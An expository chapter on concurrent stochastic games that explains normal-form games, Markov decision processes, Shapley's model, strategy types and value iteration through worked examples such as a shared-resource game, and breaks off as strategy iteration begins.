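# Concurrent Stochastic Games as a Model of Simultaneous Decisions by Several Agents

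## One-shot games, sequential decisions and the model that joins them

A concurrent stochastic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who repeatedly act at the same time in a situation that their actions change. At each stage, every player picks an action without seeing what the others pick. The combination of actions determines each player's payoff and the probability of each situation they could all face next. For example, when two boats fish the same lake, each crew decides how much to catch this season. Each crew earns money from its catch now, and the two catches together affect how many fish are left next season. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* lists advertising, pricing, fisheries, inspection and game-playing programs among the model's uses.

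A concurrent stochastic game combines two simpler models, the normal-form game, in which several players each choose once, and the Markov decision process, in which a single agent chooses many times. It helps to understand each separately, because most of what is easy or hard about the combined model comes from one of them.

### Several players, one decision

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every joint action, which is a combination of one action per player. A two-player game fits in a table. Here is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and machine learning. The row player's payoff comes first.

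| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives the higher payoff either way, and because the table is symmetric, the same is true for the column player. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

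Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. To check a candidate, we hold every strategy but one player's fixed, see whether that player can do better, and repeat for each player. Mutual cooperation fails the check because either player gains 2 by switching. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game can have more than one. In the stag hunt, another standard game, two hunters get 4 each if both go after the stag and 3 each if both settle for hares, while a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 1. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria.

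Some games have no equilibrium if each player must settle on one definite action. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever the two coins show, one player would rather have shown the other side.

Letting players randomise solves this problem. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and players then compare expected payoffs. If the row player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability 1/2 and the column player independently cooperates with probability 1/4, the four cells of the table have probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 3/8 (reading along the rows), and the row player's expected payoff is 1.375. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium points in n-person games*, described games with any finite number of players in these terms. Nash's theorem is that every finite game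 has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

Matching pennies is also a zero-sum game, meaning that there are two players and one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game we can ask how much the row player can guarantee, which is a sharper question than whether a pair of strategies is stable. Suppose the row player shows heads with probability p. The row player's expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if the column player shows heads, and 1 − 2p if the column player shows tails. The guarantee is the smaller of these two numbers, and it is largest at p = 1/2, where both are 0. The same calculation for the column player shows that tossing a fair coin holds the row player's expected payoff to 0. The value of the game is therefore 0, the expected payoff that the row player can guarantee and that the column player can hold the row player to.

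Tossing a fair coin is not a general recipe. Take the zero-sum game whose payoffs to the row player are

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 2 | −1 |

If the row player picks Row 1 with probability p, the expected payoff is 2 − 2p against Column 1 and 4p − 1 against Column 2. Both equal 1 when p = 1/2. The column player can hold the row player to an expected payoff of 1 only by choosing Column 1 with probability 2/3.

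In both games the two calculations, one for each player, end at the same number. That is no accident. The mathematician John von Neumann proved it for two-person zero-sum games in 1928, in a paper that *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* treats as the start of game theory as a field of its own. Write x and y for the two players' mixed strategies and u(x, y) for the row player's expected payoff. The minimax theorem says that for any finite table

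max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

On the left, the row player commits to a mixture first and the column player replies; on the right, the order is reversed. Since the two sides are equal, a player who reveals an optimal mixture in advance loses nothing, provided the actual draw stays secret. The value can also be computed efficiently. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) gives a linear program that finds the largest number v for which some mixture earns at least v against every action of the opponent.

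A normal-form game does not model how the players' actions change the situation they face next. Each cell of the table holds only payoffs, so the table cannot show that the lake has fewer fish after a heavy catch. Repeating the game does not fix this, because the players face the same table every time, even though they can now remember what happened and respond to it.

### One agent, many decisions

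A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a payoff r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) identifies the main difficulty as a trade-off at every state. An action with a high immediate payoff can lead to a state from which high payoffs are no longer possible.

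To compare payoffs now with payoffs later, an agent usually applies a discount factor δ, a number that is at least 0 and less than 1 and that multiplies a payoff once for every stage of delay. A payoff of 1 at every stage for ever, starting now, is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which is 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ = 0.9. Discounting can be read as impatience. Littman offers another reading, in which δ is the probability that play continues after the current move, so the 10 is the expected number of stages. Some writers, including the game theorist Abraham Neyman in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, multiply the whole sum by 1 − δ so that a steady payoff of 1 is worth 1. This change of scale affects no decision. Grand-Clément notes that the running time of most algorithms grows with 1/(1 − δ), so games with more patient agents generally take longer to solve.

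Let V(s) be the most that an agent starting in state s can expect in discounted payoffs. The Bellman equation ties these numbers together:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + δ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) },

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the payoff now plus the discounted average value of wherever the agent lands, for the best available action. The unknown V stands on both sides, which looks circular, but with δ below 1 the equations have exactly one solution.

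Garrido-Merchán works through an example in which an agent walks right along a corridor of three cells, L, M and R. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Entering R gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are zero. With δ = 0.9, the equation at M is V(M) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(M), so V(M) = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. Substituting this into the equation at L gives V(L) of about 0.857. The agent at L needs only V(M) to account for everything that might happen after it reaches M.

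Walking right is plainly best in the corridor, but a lone fisher on a private lake faces a real dilemma. A modest catch yields 3 and leaves the lake full, while a heavy catch yields 5 and ruins the lake, so that every later season yields 1. Restraint for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and a heavy catch now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is therefore better exactly when δ is above 1/2.

In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the agent never needs to randomise or remember the past. Neyman gives David Blackwell's proof that some strategy assigning one fixed action to each state is optimal from every starting state. In the Bellman equation, a mixture of actions earns an average of what the separate actions earn, so it cannot beat the best of them. As matching pennies showed, an agent may need to randomise when an opponent is also choosing.

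A Markov decision process has only one decision-maker. Littman called this view solipsistic because other agents can appear only as part of the environment, with their behaviour fixed. That is good enough for some purposes. If all the other players use strategies that depend only on the current state, the remaining player does face a Markov decision process, as Neyman points out. The state can also include a simple kind of memory. Garrido-Merchán considers an opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma who plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. The state is the opponent's next move. With δ = 0.6, the optimal strategy given by the Bellman equation is to alternate, defecting when the opponent is about to cooperate and cooperating when the opponent is about to defect. This yields 7.81, against 7.5 for steady cooperation.

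A tit-for-tat player will never change strategy in response to this pattern, but if an opponent notices it and adapts, the transition probabilities behind the calculation are wrong.

### Shapley's paper of 1953

When a second fisher uses the lake, neither model is enough, because the catches interact, as in a normal-form game, and also change the lake, as in a Markov decision process. Lloyd Shapley (1953) introduced a model that covers both in *Stochastic Games*. Raghavan describes it as a collection of payoff tables in which the players play one table at each stage, and the next table depends on the current one and the cell they just reached. Solan and Vieille (2015), in their retrospective *Stochastic games*, credit Shapley's paper with the first general dynamic model of a game.

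Shapley's original stochastic games were narrower than what the term now covers. According to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Stochastic game*, they had two players with opposed interests, finitely many states and actions, and some chance of stopping at every step, whatever the players did. Like discounting, this chance of stopping keeps expected total payoffs finite. Shapley proved that every such game has a value and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

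The two simpler models now look like special cases:

| | One state | Several states |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | a single choice, perhaps repeated | Markov decision process |
| Several players | normal-form game, or a repeated game if play continues | stochastic game |

Shapley's stochastic game predates the Markov decision process, so the table does not show the order in which the models were developed. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman dates Markov decision processes to 1957, four years after Shapley's paper, and recalls learning that the standard method for solving them had already been proved to work for the more general model. Littman, who had thought of the game as an extension of the decision process, came to see the decision process as a restricted form of the game.

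### Three names for one model

Game theorists call the model a "stochastic game", after the title of Shapley's paper. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, mostly say "Markov game", following Littman's 1994 paper, which brought the model into their field. That paper mentions the older name in passing, and Littman later learned that it was better known and wished he had used it. Garrido-Merchán observes that "stochastic" emphasizes that the model's transitions are random, while "Markov" emphasizes that they are memoryless.

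The term "concurrent stochastic game" comes from formal verification, the part of computer science that tries to prove that a system will behave as its specification requires. "Concurrent" distinguishes these games from the many turn-based games in that field, in which only one player chooses at each state. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, treat a system's interaction with its environment as a game between the two, and point out that in many models of computing both can send signals at the same instant. When players move simultaneously, a player may have to randomise, as matching pennies illustrates. In a turn-based game, a player who sees everything loses nothing by being predictable, at least when the aim is to reach a target state for certain or with probability 1.

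The three groups also want different things from the model. Game theorists mostly ask which outcomes are consistent with every player acting in their own interest, and whether such outcomes exist. Garrido-Merchán notes that game theorists treat an equilibrium as a prediction, with no guarantee that players will reach it, while learning researchers treat it as a target that an algorithm is supposed to reach. The learner typically starts without knowing the payoffs or the transition probabilities and has to discover them by playing. So a proof that an equilibrium exists may answer a game theorist's question but does little to help a learning researcher design an algorithm that reaches it.

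Verification researchers want guarantees, for example that a drone will reach its destination safely with probability at least 95%, whatever other aircraft do (He and Parker, 2026, *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*). They also want the strategy that achieves the guarantee, since it can serve as the drone's controller. In this literature, the definition of the game often does not include payoffs. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) defines a game only by its states, the two players' actions and the transition probabilities, and specifies the winning condition separately.

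Terms and notation vary between authors and fields. "Concurrent stochastic game" and "Markov game" are synonyms for He and Parker, who allow any finite number of players, whereas *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* uses "concurrent stochastic game" only for games with two players. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "Markov game" for any number of agents but, for simplicity, assumes that play stops after a fixed number of steps. Learning researchers say "policy" for strategy and "reward" for payoff, and they usually write the discount factor as γ. Game theorists often write it as δ, which verification papers tend to use for the transition function.

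## How the model is defined

Whatever letters they use, most writers build a stochastic game from the same five parts, which Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, set out in full:

- a set of players, numbered 1 to n
- a set S of states
- for every player i and state s, a set Aᵢ(s) of available actions
- a transition function, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′ when the players choose the joint action a in state s
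- a payoff function for every player i, which gives that player's payoff rᵢ(s, a)

In the basic model all the sets are finite. Play also needs an initial state, or a probability distribution over initial states.

Writers differ on whether the definition should also specify how a player combines payoffs over time. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, includes a discount factor. Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, leaves it out, because players could value the same stream of payoffs by its discounted total or by its average over the first thousand stages, and each choice gives a different game.

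Every stage runs in the same way:

1. All players see the current state s.
2. Each player i chooses an action from Aᵢ(s) without seeing what the others choose.
3. The joint action a becomes public, and each player i receives rᵢ(s, a).
4. Chance selects the next state according to P(· | s, a), and the next stage begins there.

The payoffs at each stage depend on the state in which the players acted. A crew whose catch ruins the lake still gets the full price for that catch, and the damage affects only the payoffs of later stages.

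### The shared-resource game

In one game that Hilbe and colleagues study, two players use a common resource, which is either rich or depleted. At every stage, each player either shows restraint or overuses the resource ("cooperates" or "defects" in their terms). Restraint lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2 if the resource is rich, but by only 1.2 if it is depleted. Overuse changes neither player's payoff. Play starts in the rich state. In the table, the row player's action and payoff come first.

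| Joint action | Payoffs when rich | Payoffs when depleted | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| restrain, restrain | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 | rich |
| restrain, overuse | −1, 2 | −1, 1.2 | depleted |
| overuse, restrain | 2, −1 | 1.2, −1 | depleted |
| overuse, overuse | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | depleted |

In either state, overusing gives a player an immediate payoff 1 higher than restraining does, whatever the other player does. Each state taken alone is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Joint restraint gives each player 1 when the resource is rich and 0.2 when it is depleted. Finding out whether the prospect of losing the rich state can sustain restraint requires analysing the game's equilibria.

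Hilbe and colleagues give two reasons for calling this a stochastic game even though nothing in the last column is random. Certainty is a special case of probability, with every P(s′ | s, a) equal to 0 or 1, and the next state can still depend on chance if the players randomise. Suppose each player restrains with probability 0.8, independently of the other. The next state is then rich with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A player who switches to restraining for certain raises this to 0.8, the most one player can achieve alone. A player who switches to overusing for certain lowers it to 0, so either player can deplete the resource alone, but restoring it requires both to restrain.

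The rules themselves can also involve chance. In a variant that Hilbe and colleagues also analyse, joint restraint in the depleted state restores the rich state only with some probability q. If q is 1/2 and each player still restrains with probability 0.8, a depleted resource recovers at the next stage with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.32.

Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, use a code for two-state games like these. The code lists the probability that the next state is rich after two, one or no players restrain, first from the rich state and then from the depleted one. The shared-resource game is (1, 0, 0; 1, 0, 0). The code (1, 0, 0; 1, 1, 1) describes a game with a "time-out", in which a depleted resource recovers after one stage whatever the players do. If every entry must be 0 or 1,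 there are 2⁶ = 64 transition rules, and all of them are compatible with the same payoffs.

### Histories and strategies

A history lists, in order, the states visited and the joint actions chosen so far, ending with the current state. A strategy gives the probability of choosing each available action after every possible history. In the shared-resource game, there are four joint actions per stage, so by the eleventh stage there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, or more than a million, and a strategy has to cover them all.

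For this reason most work concentrates on strategies that ignore most of the history.

| Type | What the choice depends on | Example in the shared-resource game |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | current state | restrain when rich, overuse when depleted |
| Markov | current state and stage number | restrain when rich until stage 9, then always overuse |
| Memory-one | current state and last joint action | restrain if both players did the same thing last time |
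| Finite-memory | current state and a bounded amount of stored information | overuse for three stages after the other player overuses, then restrain again |
| General | whole history | restrain if the other player has restrained in at least 90% of stages |

Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, call stationary strategies "memoryless". They describe a strategy with memory as a pair of functions, one that updates the memory at each stage and one that picks the next move from the current state and the memory. A strategy has finite memory if the memory can take only finitely many values, and it is memoryless if it can take only one. The last strategy in the table needs infinite memory because it keeps a count that grows without bound.

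A Markov strategy is mainly useful when the game has a known last stage. As Farina notes, the best action then usually depends on how much time is left, so a stationary strategy is typically not optimal.

Two of the strategies in the table show what an extra bit of memory can do. The memory-one example has the name win-stay, lose-shift. Suppose both players use it, and the column player overuses by mistake at the first stage:

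| Stage | State | Joint action | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rich | restrain, overuse | −1, 2 |
| 2 | depleted | overuse, overuse | 0, 0 |
| 3 | depleted | restrain, restrain | 0.2, 0.2 |
| 4 | rich | restrain, restrain | 1, 1 |

The players acted differently at stage 1, so both overuse at stage 2. They acted alike at stage 2, so both restrain at stage 3, and the resource recovers. If both players had used the stationary strategy in the table, the same mistake would have left them in the depleted state, overusing for ever. A stationary strategy has to treat stages 2 and 3 alike because the state is the same.

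The state sometimes contains all the information about past play that a strategy needs. Hilbe and colleagues list a strategy called Grim, under which a player restrains only if everyone restrained at the previous stage. In this game Grim is identical to the stationary strategy in the table, because after the first stage the resource is rich exactly when both players restrained at the previous stage.

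The same overlap reduces the number of distinct memory-one strategies. With two states and four possible last joint actions, a deterministic memory-one strategy specifies an action for each of the eight combinations, so Kleshnina and colleagues count 2⁸ = 256 strategies (leaving aside the first move). In the shared-resource game, the last joint action determines the current state, so only four of the eight combinations can occur, and the 256 strategies produce only 16 distinct ways of playing. Hilbe and colleagues prove a general version of this for games in which the joint action alone determines the next state.

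Definitions also differ in what the history includes. Sorin and Farina include past actions, while Chatterjee and Henzinger let a strategy respond only to the sequence of states. In the shared-resource game, that sequence shows that someone overused the resource but not who. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, can therefore be defined only if the history includes actions.

Any of these strategies can be randomised or pure, where pure means that it never randomises. The shared-resource game has four pure stationary strategies, and a randomised stationary strategy specifies a probability of restraint for each of the two states.

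A player can randomise over a whole game in two ways. A player with a mixed strategy draws a complete pure plan at the start and follows it to the end, while a player with a behavioural strategy makes a fresh draw after every history. Kuhn's theorem, which Sorin applies to stochastic games, states that the two kinds of strategy are equivalent as long as players remember what they did and what they knew. For every strategy of either kind, there is one of the other kind that produces the same probabilities against any opponents.

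Neyman shows how to make the conversion for a single decision-maker. After a given history, we keep only the plans that agree with the player's actions so far. The probability of each next action is the share of those plans' total probability that belongs to plans prescribing it. For example, a player might toss one coin at the start and then either restrain for ever or overuse for ever. In the behavioural version, the player restrains with probability 1/2 at the first stage and afterwards repeats their own last action with probability 1, which requires memory.

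### From strategies to probabilities

A strategy profile is a list of strategies, one for each player. The profile and the initial state determine the probability of any finite history, which we can calculate one stage at a time. The players randomise independently, so at each stage we multiply the probabilities of their chosen actions, and then multiply by the probability of the transition that follows.

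If each player in the shared-resource game restrains with probability 0.8 in either state, the probability that both restrain at the first stage and only the row player overuses at the second is (0.8 × 0.8) × (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.1024. The transitions involved have probability 1, so they do not change the product.

A play is an infinite sequence of states and joint actions. Chatterjee and Henzinger define the distribution over plays by assigning a probability to each set of plays that share the same opening, because a single play usually has probability zero. For example, the probability that both players restrain throughout the first ten stages is 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.012, and the probability that they restrain forever is 0. The probabilities assigned to openings determine the probability of every event that matters in practice, including events about the infinite future such as "the resource is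 rich infinitely often". A player's expected payoff is an average over this distribution.

The calculation becomes much simpler if all strategies are stationary. The states then form a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In the example, the chain moves to the rich state with probability 0.64 from either state. A player's expected payoff is 0.8 at a stage that starts rich and 0.16 at one that starts depleted. The first stage starts rich, so the expected payoff there is 0.8, and at each later stage it is 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 0.5696.

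Memory-one strategies also produce a Markov chain, but we have to track the last joint action as well as the state. Hilbe and colleagues work with m · 2ⁿ combinations for m states and n players with two actions each. This gives 8 combinations for the shared-resource game and 2,048 for a two-state game with ten players.

### Repeated games, single agents and turns

Restricting one part of the definition at a time gives several more familiar models. A game with a single state is a repeated game, as our example would be if the shared resource could never become depleted. Hilbe and colleagues point out that we can also treat any stochastic game with n players as a repeated game with n + 1 players, in which the extra player picks the next state by following the transition function.

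A stochastic game with a single player is a Markov decision process. A player in a larger game also faces a Markov decision process when all the other players follow fixed stationary strategies. Farina gives the formulas for this case, in which the player's payoffs and transition probabilities are averages over what the others do. For example, suppose the column player restrains with probability 0.8 in every state. In the rich state, the row player's expected payoff is then 0.6 from restraining and 1.6 from overusing, and the next state is rich with probability 0.8 if the row player restrains and 0 if the row player overuses. If no player ever has more than one action, the model reduces to a Markov chain.

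Chatterjee and Henzinger mention a notation in which chance counts as half a player, so a Markov decision process is a 1½-player game and a turn-based game with random transitions is a 2½-player game.

In a turn-based game, at most one player has a real choice at each state. Chess is turn-based, and so is Monopoly, even though it uses dice. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* also calls these "switching-control games". The concurrent definition already covers them, because we can give every waiting player a single available action. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for research on learning in games, calls this action PASS.

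### What changes when players choose at once

Converting simultaneous moves into turns takes more care than the reverse. De Alfaro and colleagues use a game called Left-or-Right to show why randomising matters. One player throws to the left or right while the other stands on the left or right. If they pick the same side, the throw hits and the thrower reaches the goal. Otherwise, they try again from the same state.

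If the thrower follows a deterministic strategy, an opponent who knows it can work out each throw from the history and stand on the other side, so no deterministic strategy guarantees the thrower any chance of a hit. If the thrower instead tosses a fair coin to choose a side before each throw, each throw hits with probability 1/2, whatever the opponent does. The probability of missing ten times in a row is then below 0.1%, and the thrower eventually hits with probability 1.

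If the players move in turn instead, the result depends on the order. If the thrower moves second and can see where the opponent is standing, the first throw hits and the thrower does not need a coin. If the thrower moves first and the opponent can see the throw coming, no strategy ever hits, even a randomised one.

We have to hide the first move to turn simultaneous choices into successive ones without changing the game. *OpenSpiel* does this for rock, paper, scissors. The first player writes an action on a piece of paper and puts it face down, then the second player does the same. The second player cannot tell which of three histories has occurred, so must choose one action, or one mixture of actions, for all three. If the first player's paper lay face up, the second player could choose a separate reply to each action and would always win.

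Players choose "at the same time" if each chooses without knowing the others' moves. De Alfaro and colleagues also apply the model to distributed systems, in which no player learns the others' moves until their combined effect appears. Two fishing crews that leave harbour hours apart still choose simultaneously, provided neither knows the other's catch when it decides on its own catch.

Hidden moves also explain why sources seem to disagree about whether these games have perfect information. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in games, classes simultaneous-action games such as StarCraft and Diplomacy as games of imperfect information, along with card games such as poker. Chatterjee and Henzinger say that the players in their concurrent games have perfect information, meaning that both always know the state. Both descriptions fit the standard model, where the only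 hidden information is the action each player is currently choosing. Those actions are revealed at the end of the stage, so everyone starts the next stage with the same knowledge. *OpenSpiel* notes that methods in the style of the Bellman equation can sometimes solve simultaneous-move games, although they fail for games with hidden information in general.

### What the definition assumes

The standard model assumes that every player sees the current state. According to Sorin, this assumption gives the game its simple recursive structure, in which we can analyse play from any state onwards as a game of its own. If some players cannot see the state, the game loses this structure and the problem becomes considerably harder.

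The model also assumes that players see one another's past actions. This matters less when players use stationary strategies, which ignore that information. Sorin describes a generalisation in which each player receives only a signal, whose probabilities depend on the state and the joint action. In the shared-resource game, a player could infer the other's action from their own payoff. When the resource is rich, a player who restrained gets 1 if the other also restrained and −1 if the other overused, while a player who overused gets 2 or 0 in the same two cases. The same inference is possible in the depleted state.

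All players act simultaneously, exactly once per stage. The model does not specify how long a stage lasts. Hilbe and colleagues suggest a year for farmers who share a pasture, and the length of a task for a work team whose next assignment depends on its performance. Longer stages generally call for a lower discount factor. The players may also act faster than their surroundings respond, for example if a pasture degrades only after several seasons of overgrazing. Hilbe and colleagues handle this by adding states that count consecutive bad seasons.

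Storing history in the state makes the Markov assumption, which the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* treats as the defining property of a stochastic game, less restrictive. The state can record any finite part of the past that affects what happens next, and it can include the date if the rules change with time. This makes the game larger. Recording the last ten joint actions of two players with two actions each could multiply the number of states by about a million.

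In the usual analysis, the players know the rules, including the transition probabilities and one another's payoffs. A strategy can be defined without this knowledge, since it is only a rule for responding to histories, but a player needs the knowledge to work out which strategy is best, unless the player can learn the rules during play.

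## Computing expected future payoffs with discounting

If we know the rules of a game and every player's strategy is stationary, we can find the expected future payoffs by solving linear equations. Suppose that both players in the shared-resource game restrain with probability 0.8 when the resource is rich and never when it is depleted, and that the discount factor δ is 0.9. A depleted resource then stays depleted, and each player gets 0 from that point on. In the rich state, each player expects 0.8 now, and the resource stays rich with probability 0.64. A player's expected discounted payoff V from the rich state therefore satisfies

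V = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.64 × V,

so V = 0.8/0.424, or about 1.89.

If the players also restrain with probability 0.8 when the resource is depleted, both states matter and we need an equation for each:

V(rich) = 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.64 V(rich) + 0.36 V(depleted))

V(depleted) = 0.16 + 0.9 × (0.64 V(rich) + 0.36 V(depleted)).

The solution is about 5.93 for the rich state and 5.29 for the depleted one. Giving a depleted resource a chance to recover roughly triples each player's expected payoff from the start.

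In general, each player has one equation per state. Let r be the list of the player's expected payoffs at the current stage and P the matrix of transition probabilities that the strategies produce. The equations are V = r + δPV. Attia and Oliu-Barton point out in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* that this system always has exactly one solution and that each entry of V is a ratio of two determinants. The same method works for strategies with finite memory if we count the memory as part of the state.

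These calculations give a strategy's expected payoff, but they don't establish whether the player could do better. If the column player keeps to the first strategy above, the row player faces a Markov decision process. Always restraining in the rich state gives V = 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, or about 2.14, while overusing gives 1.6. So the row player should stop randomising, but the column player may then want to change strategy too. A general-sum game can have several equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs, and an equation due to Shapley determines them.

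### Shapley's equation

Suppose we already know the value V(s′) of a zero-sum game from every state s′ that could come next. The choice at the current state s is then an ordinary one-shot game. If the row player picks a and the column player picks b, the entry in its table is the row player's payoff now plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

r(s, a, b) + δ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′).

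Shapley's equation states that V(s) is the value of this table, for every state s:

V(s) = val { r(s, a, b) + δ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) }.

Here "val" stands for the minimax value of a one-shot game, which we can compute with a linear program. If the column player has only one action, val becomes a maximum and the equation reduces to the Bellman equation.

For example, in an interception game, an attacker chooses a route, L or R, and a defender chooses which route to guard. The attacker is the row player.

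| | Defender guards L | Defender guards R |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes L | 0, play ends | 1, play continues |
| Attacker takes R | 1, play ends | 0, play ends |

"Play ends" means that the game moves to an absorbing state where all payoffs are 0. If V is the value while play continues and δ = 0.9, the one-shot game in Shapley's equation is

| | Defender guards L | Defender guards R |
|---|---|---|
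| Attacker takes L | 0 | 1 + 0.9V |
| Attacker takes R | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the attacker takes L with probability p. The expected payoff is 1 − p if the defender guards L and p(1 + 0.9V) if the defender guards R. The attacker's guarantee is highest when the two are equal, which happens at p = 1/(2 + 0.9V). The guarantee is then 1 − p, and since it must equal V, we get

V = (1 + 0.9V)/(2 + 0.9V), or 0.9V² + 1.1V − 1 = 0.

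The positive solution is V = (−1.1 + √4.81)/1.8, or about 0.607. The negative solution cannot be the value, because the attacker never loses anything. The attacker takes L with probability 0.393, and by the same calculation, the defender guards L with probability 0.607.

If future payoffs did not count, both players would choose each route with probability 0.5. The chance of further play makes an unguarded L worth more to the attacker, but the attacker takes L less often because the defender now has more reason to guard it. If the attacker still took L half the time, the defender could guard L every time, which would end play immediately and limit the attacker's expected payoff to 0.5.

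### Why the equation has exactly one solution

We still have to show that Shapley's equation has exactly one solution and that this solution is the value of the infinite game. To prove this, we put any list u of estimated state values into the right-hand side of the equation, which gives a new list, T(u). The rule T is now known as the Shapley operator, and a solution of the equation is a list that T leaves unchanged.

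Sorin derives the key property of T from two facts about one-shot games. Raising some entries of a table never lowers its value, and adding the same number to every entry raises the value by exactly that number. If two lists of estimates, u and w, differ by at most d in any state, then each table entry computed from u is at most δd above the corresponding entry computed from w, because the tables multiply future values by δ. The two facts then imply that each entry of T(u) is at most δd above the same entry of T(w). Swapping u and w gives the same bound in the other direction. Applying T therefore multiplies the largest difference between two lists by at most δ, which makes T a contraction.

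There cannot be two solutions, because T would have to leave both unchanged while also bringing them closer together. To find a solution, we start with any list and apply T repeatedly. Each step changes the list by at most δ times as much as the previous step did, so the lists converge to a limit that T leaves unchanged.

The solution V gives the value of the infinite game from each initial state. Suppose that in every state the row player uses an optimal mixture for that state's one-shot game computed with V. Whatever the column player does at a stage that starts in state s, the expected payoff at that stage plus δ times the expected V of the next state is at least V(s). Applying this to each of the first k stages shows that the expected discounted payoff from those stages, plus δᵏ times the expected V of the state that follows, is at least V at the initial state. As k grows, the δᵏ term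 vanishes, so the row player's expected discounted payoff in the infinite game is at least V at the initial state. By the same argument, the column player can keep this payoff from exceeding V at the initial state.

V is therefore the value, and both players have optimal stationary strategies. Even an opponent who remembers every past move gains nothing from doing so. Shapley proved this in 1953. Without discounting, the shrinking factor would be 1 and the proof would fail.

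Shapley's original games had a chance of stopping instead of a discount factor. If no payoff is larger than M and play stops with probability at least q at every stage, the expected total is at most M/q, as the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* show. The proof above then works with 1 − q in place of δ. It also extends beyond finite games. Feng and Guo (2026), in *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting*, use a contraction argument to obtain a value and stationary equilibrium strategies when either player can stop the game, the discount factor can vary with the state and payoffs may be unbounded.

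### Value iteration

The proof also provides an algorithm called value iteration, which starts with any estimates, usually 0 for every state, and applies T repeatedly until the estimates barely change. If we start from 0, the estimate after k steps is the value of a game that stops after k stages.

In the interception game, each step replaces V with (1 + 0.9V)/(2 + 0.9V). The last column of the table gives an error bound that we can calculate without knowing the true value.

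| Step | Estimate of V | Attacker's probability of L | True error | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.107 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.592 | 0.408 | 0.015 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.607 | 0.393 | 0.0003 | 0.017 |

The bound comes from the contraction property. A lemma in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) implies that if applying T changes the estimates by at most ε, the old estimates are within ε/(1 − δ) of the true values. The new estimates are within δε/(1 − δ), which is 9ε when δ = 0.9. At step 3 the estimate changes by 0.0133, so the new estimate is within 0.12 of the true value.

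We can also bound the number of steps in advance. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and we start from 0, the error after k steps is at most δᵏ/(1 − δ). This bound falls below 0.001 after 88 steps when δ = 0.9, 1,146 when δ = 0.99 and 13,809 when δ = 0.999.

The interception game needs only 4 steps because play rarely continues. Under the optimal strategies, it continues only if the attacker takes L and the defender guards R, which has probability 0.393 × 0.393, or about 0.154. Close to the solution, each step therefore multiplies the error by about 0.9 × 0.154 = 0.14, whereas the general bound must also hold for games that never end.

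Good estimates also yield good strategies. If the estimates are within ε of the true values and the row player uses mixtures that are optimal for the estimated tables, the contraction property implies that the row player's guarantee is at most 2δε/(1 − δ) below the value. An attacker who relies on the first estimate, 0.5, takes L with probability 0.408 and can guarantee 0.592. This is only 0.015 less than the best possible guarantee, although the estimate was off by 0.107.

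### Strategy iteration

Strategy iteration, or policy iteration in the learning literature, improves a strategy directly. We start with any stationary strategy for the row player and repeat two steps:

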